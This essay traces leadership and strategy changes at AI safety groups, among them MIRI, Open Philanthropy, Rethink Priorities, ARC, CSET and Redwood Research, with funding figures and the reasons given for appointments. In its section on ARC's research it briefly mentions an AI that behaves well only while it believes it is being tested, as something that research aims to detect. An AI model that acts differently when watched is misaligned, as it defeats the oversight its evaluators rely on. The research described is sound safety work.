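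His reply suggests that the handover changed more than titles, but it concerns management and barely covers strategy. Bourgon explained the strategy separately in January 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected and made them even more pessimistic about solving alignment in time. The public and policymakers had also reacted better than MIRI expected to warnings about extinction, including a podcast interview that Yudkowsky gave in February 2023 and his article in *TIME* that March. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would "likely" rank above research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called them the new top priority, without that qualification.

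MIRI changed its leadership and its strategy in the same months, and presented the two changes as coinciding. The new kind of work seems to have helped determine who should lead, more than the reverse, and Bourgon probably did not bring the strategy with him. Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on their main research more than two years earlier. The reaction to ChatGPT gave them something else to try, and Soares then cited that opening as a reason to hand over.

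### A dissent, and a test with donors

MIRI printed an objection to the strategy in the notes to its announcement. The objection is signed only "Lisa", evidently Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had recently hired to manage its research. She agreed that MIRI could help to push for regulation in the short term, but thought its longer-term advantage lay in research and wanted it to hire more people to do experiments. She thought government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also expected more from influencing the companies than from substantial regulation within the next one to three years.

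A reader of the announcement questioned the premise that alignment research would take too long. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many from similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed it was unnecessary. Another worry was that MIRI would lose credibility if the field soon made, or appeared to make, progress on alignment. One reply was that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it proved wrong.

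Thiergart's forecast about regulation held up well for the first year. Bourgon had been encouraged by the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, one of which he attended in 2023. Berger (2025) of Open Philanthropy observed in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the forums led to no meaningful legislation in 2024, and that politicians had less appetite for AI safety than the year before. This does not settle whether MIRI would have achieved more through research, which its leaders had already tried for most of two decades.

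Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the most visible part of the new work, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller arguing that superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Both are on MIRI's communications team of about seven people. A second team works on governance and has drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

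In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI (2025) aimed to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from a fund that matched their gifts. It said it did not know how many past supporters would pay for communications and governance. MIRI later reported raising $3.4 million, made up of $1.8 million from small donors and the full matching grant.

Donors gave about two-fifths of what MIRI had asked for, so the new work attracted less money than its leaders had hoped. But they had called the goal ambitious, and there was no recent fundraiser for the old work to compare this one with. The shortfall was not an emergency, because MIRI had expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve before any new donations, and its central forecast for spending in 2026 was $8 million.

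### Open Philanthropy's two chief executives

Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger had worked together since 2011, when the future Open Philanthropy was a project inside GiveWell. In 2021 Berger joined Karnofsky as co-chief executive. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that the promotion formalised a division of labour that had developed over time. Karnofsky kept the causes aimed at the very long-run future, chiefly AI risk and pandemics, while Berger oversaw global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. Both reported directly to the board.

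Karnofsky then decided to work on AI himself. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (February 2023), he said he planned to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would promise not to build or release systems that a systematic evaluation showed to be too risky. Berger would be sole chief executive during this leave, as he had been during Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021.

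The arrangement became permanent on 27 July 2023, when Karnofsky announced it on the board's behalf in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023). Karnofsky stayed as director of AI strategy. He had considered joining or starting another AI safety organisation but thought Open Philanthropy was the best place for him, at least for the moment. On 29 April 2024 he left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024) said he would continue the same work on AI there.

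Interest in AI therefore caused this handover, but Open Philanthropy had already been funding work on AI safety since 2015. Berger credited Karnofsky with changing his mind about global catastrophes and persuading the organisation to give them much more weight.

### AI grants under Berger

As soon as Karnofsky announced his leave, a reader worried that Berger, who had run global health, would spend less on AI. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, had just written under the announcement that he was "frankly somewhat relieved" to see Karnofsky work on AI directly. Moskovitz replied that the reader had oversimplified Berger's views, and that he, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger had always decided the balance between causes together. He expected spending on existential risk to rise, because the FTX Foundation had disappeared and he now thought advanced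 AI would come sooner.

The later totals support him. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure, and committed $352 million in August alone. Grants for biosecurity, the other main cause in Karnofsky's old portfolio, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already passed $150 million for 2026 when the post appeared.

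AI's share of funding also grew in 2025. AI funding more than doubled, while Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that total giving grew by over 50%, to more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving that year to reflect its work with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

These figures begin in 2024, so they don't rule out a dip just after the handover, and there is some evidence of a slow start. In March 2025 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and that this pace was too slow. "We're now playing catchup," he added. He explained that the organisation had struggled to hire senior people, had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and had been slow to notice that better AI models made such research more useful. Open Philanthropy had failed to find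 an experienced outsider to run the technical grants, and a colleague took them over late in 2024.

Leadership of the wider AI portfolio also changed several times. Lempel, back from Effective Ventures, became interim head of work on global catastrophic risks early in 2024 (Berger 2024, *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*). Emily Oehlsen, who had succeeded Berger as head of global health and wellbeing, took over AI in March 2025. The steepest growth in AI grants therefore came under Oehlsen and Berger, who had both made their careers in global health and wellbeing.

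No one can know whether Karnofsky would have moved faster. Some of the delay came from unfilled jobs, and his departure is unlikely to have helped with that. Berger's background did not pull money away from AI, despite fears that it would. Coefficient Giving attributes the growth in its AI funding to the speed of AI progress and to a wave of new donations it expects. Its main funders also wanted to give faster, and any chief executive would have faced the same pressures.

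### Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

A year after Berger became sole chief executive, Rethink Priorities made a very similar change, in which the co-leader more drawn to AI gave up general management to concentrate on it. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford had founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 and run it together as it grew to more than 60 staff. In July 2024, Davis became sole chief executive and Wildeford stayed to work on AI. Rethink Priorities cited its future growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI.

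Wildeford did much of his AI work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank he co-founded that researches how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, with an emphasis on national security. He was already its chief advisory executive when Davis took sole charge of Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities was the institute's fiscal sponsor, so IAPS's position was much like CEA's inside Effective Ventures. In a late-2025 review of the year, Davis (2025) described the institute's spin-out as "upcoming" and acknowledged that it had put extra demands on his operations staff.

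IAPS changed its leadership while it was preparing to leave. In 2025 it announced, in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*, that its new executive director would be Marron, who had joined only in October 2024 as director of policy and engagement. She had previously worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Wildeford became chief strategy officer, responsible for long-term vision and research priorities. This was his second move away from general management in little more than a year, and both times he kept a say in the work on AI. Marron's background suits an institute that wants influence in Washington, but IAPS already worked on AI policy before she arrived, so her appointment did not change its cause.

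Rethink Priorities kept a good deal of its own AI work. One team built a model for judging whether an AI system might be conscious, and estimated how many such "digital minds" could exist by 2050. Another used Open Philanthropy money to survey public attitudes to AI. The organisation also gave administrative support to outside AI safety groups such as Apollo Research and Truthful AI. Davis planned an AI Cognition Initiative for 2026 to continue the research on digital minds and study how AI systems behave when they face risky choices.

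Rethink Priorities still budgeted more for other causes. It expected to spend about $1.6 million on animal welfare and $1 million on global health in 2025. Its digital minds team had $825,000, which also paid for that team's work on comparing causes. A new AI Strategy team had only $25,000, but Davis thought it could use another $525,000 by the end of 2026. The new team was to study AI governance, policy and strategy, so Rethink Priorities was starting to rebuild in-house the kind of research that would soon leave with IAPS.

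## Changes at the top of the Alignment Research Center, CSET and Redwood Research

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), CSET and Redwood Research have all studied AI since they were founded, but a new leader could still change the kind of work they did or their standing with governments and AI companies. Two of the three founding leaders left for jobs in the US government.

| Group | Handover | When | Published reason |
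|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Paul Christiano to Jacob Hilton | 2024 or later | Christiano took a government job |
| ARC | Hilton back to Christiano | 2026 | Christiano wanted to push ARC's research forward |
| CSET | Jason Matheny to Dewey Murdick | 2021 | Matheny took White House jobs |
| CSET | Murdick to Helen Toner | September 2025 | None |
| Redwood Research | Nate Thomas to Buck Shlegeris | About 2023 | None |

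### ARC and the team that became METR

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded ARC as a small group working on theory. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes and started a second project, ARC Evals, to explore how outsiders could test the most advanced AI models. Christiano kept working on theory, according to the team's account, quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*.

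The testing team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC. A week later it published a description of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to stronger precautions as their models become more dangerous. On 4 December it announced its new name, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and its move into a separate nonprofit. METR called this the end of an "incubation period", so ARC had probably not meant to keep the project permanently. In April 2024 Emma Abele moved from president of METR to executive director, and Barnes became head of research.

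The split probably changed ARC more than Christiano's departure a few months later. ARC had been doing both theoretical work, which mainly interested other researchers, and tests, which mattered to companies and governments that needed to know what a model could do. Once METR left, ARC was left with only the theory, which it has continued under both of its leaders since. Losing a founder matters a great deal in such a small group, especially one built around his ideas, but it did not end a line of work at ARC.

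### Christiano at the AI Safety Institute

The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. In an announcement dated 16 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety (NIST, 2024). His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, chiefly for abilities that bear on national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* also credited him with launching the testing project that became METR. The government therefore wanted him largely for the kind of work that ARC had just given up.

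News of the appointment had leaked before the announcement. According to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, NIST employees had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to EA and longtermism, a view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process, and Raimondo reportedly made the choice herself.

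The evidence for a revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to resign. After the official announcement, Ars Technica looked for public signs that anyone had resigned or planned to, and found none.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for this work. He also welcomed a quick hire, because the order set tight deadlines. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since they were used to carefully measuring things that exist and the institute was going to test for risks that were still hypothetical. He said he hoped Raimondo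 would reconsider if the appointment drove out NIST's best scientists.

Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director had not replied to VentureBeat by the time it published its article, and the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. In her announcement, Raimondo called her appointees "the best in their fields" and did not mention the dispute.

Christiano stayed on after the administration that hired him left office. In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. Christiano lists himself as a former technical lead of both the institute and the centre, and as a current adviser to the centre. This suggests that officials in two very different administrations found him useful, but it does not settle whether his views influenced the tests.

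### ARC under Hilton, and Christiano's return

Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and worked at OpenAI before leading ARC. According to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, ARC under him worked on the theoretical foundations of mechanistic interpretability. This field tries to explain how the calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour.

Christiano came back as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. ARC lists both among its five full-time researchers. Its board consists of Christiano, Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and Ben Hoskin. Christiano therefore sits on the board that supervises him, whereas MIRI's chief executive does not sit on MIRI's board.

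ARC still does the theoretical research it was founded to do, but its programme is more specific than "alignment theory". Its researchers want to explain a trained network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in situations unlike its training, and then use those predictions to correct the training. They hope to catch problems such as an AI that behaves well only while it believes people are testing it. The plan assumes that good explanations exist even for networks with trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also makes the riskier assumption that a computer can find an explanation with not much more computation than it took to train the network.

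Christiano has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and serves on the board's safety and security committee. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That rules out the main task the government gave him in 2024. His seat at OpenAI would be more awkward for ARC if ARC still tested companies' models, but METR does that now. Christiano used to advise METR and sit on its board, and METR's *Paul Christiano* lists him as no longer affiliated.

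### Three directors at CSET

CSET is part of Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. A university centre like this normally has no trustees of its own to hire its director, so the university appoints one, usually through the dean of the centre's school. Georgetown also receives CSET's grants, so it is much like a fiscal sponsor, except that nobody expects the centre to leave.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, and filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, investigated the grant. Matheny, CSET's founding director, had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Georgetown University promised nonpartisan analysis of what AI and other new technologies mean for national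 security.

CSET announced Matheny's move to the White House on 8 March 2021, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He took senior posts on technology and national security at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He later led RAND, a large policy research institute that became part of the argument over EA's influence at NIST. In December 2023 members of Congress from both parties complained that NIST had not announced an open competition for research grants connected with the AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat reported that the complaint centred on a possible grant to RAND, which it described as having ties to EA.

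CSET aims to prepare its staff for government, so losing a director to the White House was close to a success. By August 2021, former employees were working at the National Security Council, in Congress and elsewhere in government, and current employees were serving as fellows in the legislative and executive branches. ARC did not have this aim, and the person its research depended on most left for government.

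Murdick had been CSET's first director of data science. He began as interim director, as CNAS's profile *Dr. Dewey Murdick* lists him, and was director by August 2021. That month CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had added $42 million to its grant, bringing total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. The main funder clearly had not lost confidence when the founder left. Murdick said the money let researchers choose the most important topics instead of working toward short-term deliverables.

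Toner succeeded Murdick on 2 September 2025. She had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, had helped shape CSET's strategy since 2019, and was running its technical research grants programme. In CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), the school's dean, Joel Hellman, called her "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up". CSET did not mention a search or give a reason for Murdick's departure. He stayed at Georgetown as a professor and now studies how students can work with AI without losing the habit of critical thinking, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*.

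CSET sometimes called Toner executive director in the autumn of 2025, but it still called her "interim" executive director when she testified to a Senate committee on 22 April 2026. CSET has since removed "interim" from her profile, *Helen Toner*.

In an interview CSET published when she took over, Toner said its mission would not change. She planned to continue work on the responsible use of AI for national security, the workforce, and China and its competition with the United States. She praised Murdick for letting researchers disagree in public instead of imposing a house view, and said she would do the same. She also said that researchers in 2019 had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic AI and abstract speculation about advanced AI, but could now often study advanced systems directly.

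CSET's output since then fits that description. In January 2026 it drew attention with a workshop report on how AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research. But CSET had also published work on AI safety under Murdick, including a long series of introductory papers that Toner co-wrote, so the newer subject looks more like a response to AI progress than a change of direction. CSET now also lists biotechnology as a subject, alongside AI and advanced computing. Less is public about its finances. The funding announced in 2021 ran only to 2025, the year Toner took over, and CSET did not discuss funding when it introduced her.

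### Redwood Research's quiet handover

Redwood Research appears never to have publicly announced its change of chief executive, and the year is uncertain. In 2021 Nate Thomas was chief executive and Buck Shlegeris was chief technology officer. According to Redwood's profile *Nate Thomas*, Thomas held the job for two years, then became chief executive of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and remained chair of Redwood's board. Redwood's work began in 2021, so the handover probably took place in 2023. Redwood's profile *Buck Shlegeris* lists Shlegeris as CEO and mentions his earlier work at MIRI. Neither profile gives a date or a reason for the change.

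While he was running Redwood, Thomas told critics on the EA Forum that its most important error had been growing too quickly. Karnofsky had warned him about this more than once. The growth had put pressure on inexperienced managers and contributed to some employees having an unexpectedly bad time. Thomas also thought Redwood was producing too little research. He did not suggest that he might step down. He said he was excited about helping the remaining researchers develop and felt much better about Redwood than he had six months earlier. Saying he left because of any of this would be a guess.

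His next job was at Constellation, which began as an office that Redwood ran in Berkeley and shared with other groups, including ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. When critics judged Redwood's research against about $20 million of funding, Thomas pointed out that around a third of that money was for running Constellation. Constellation now has its own leadership under an interim chief executive, and The Org's *Nate Thomas* lists him as an adviser. Redwood, like ARC, has thus given up a second activity since its early years. As Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Redwood's researchers began to doubt one of their main lines of work in late 2022, probably before the handover, and Redwood later turned to other AI safety research.

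### What the groups told the public

CSET published the most about a handover. It gave an exact starting date, a statement from the dean and an interview about priorities, but did not say why Murdick was leaving. The Commerce Department announced Christiano's departure from ARC, and he explained his return himself. Hilton's time in charge is harder to trace because ARC's staff list now shows him only as a researcher. None of the three organizations was as open as MIRI, which published a colleague's objection alongside its new strategy.

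The groups' different audiences may explain some of this. CSET advises policymakers, who need to know who speaks for it. Redwood is a small research group, and in 2021 its board consisted of Thomas, Christiano and Karnofsky, whose organisation was one of its funders. People that close to an organisation do not need a press release, but without one, other researchers, possible recruits and smaller donors cannot tell whether a chief executive chose to leave or the board wanted a change.
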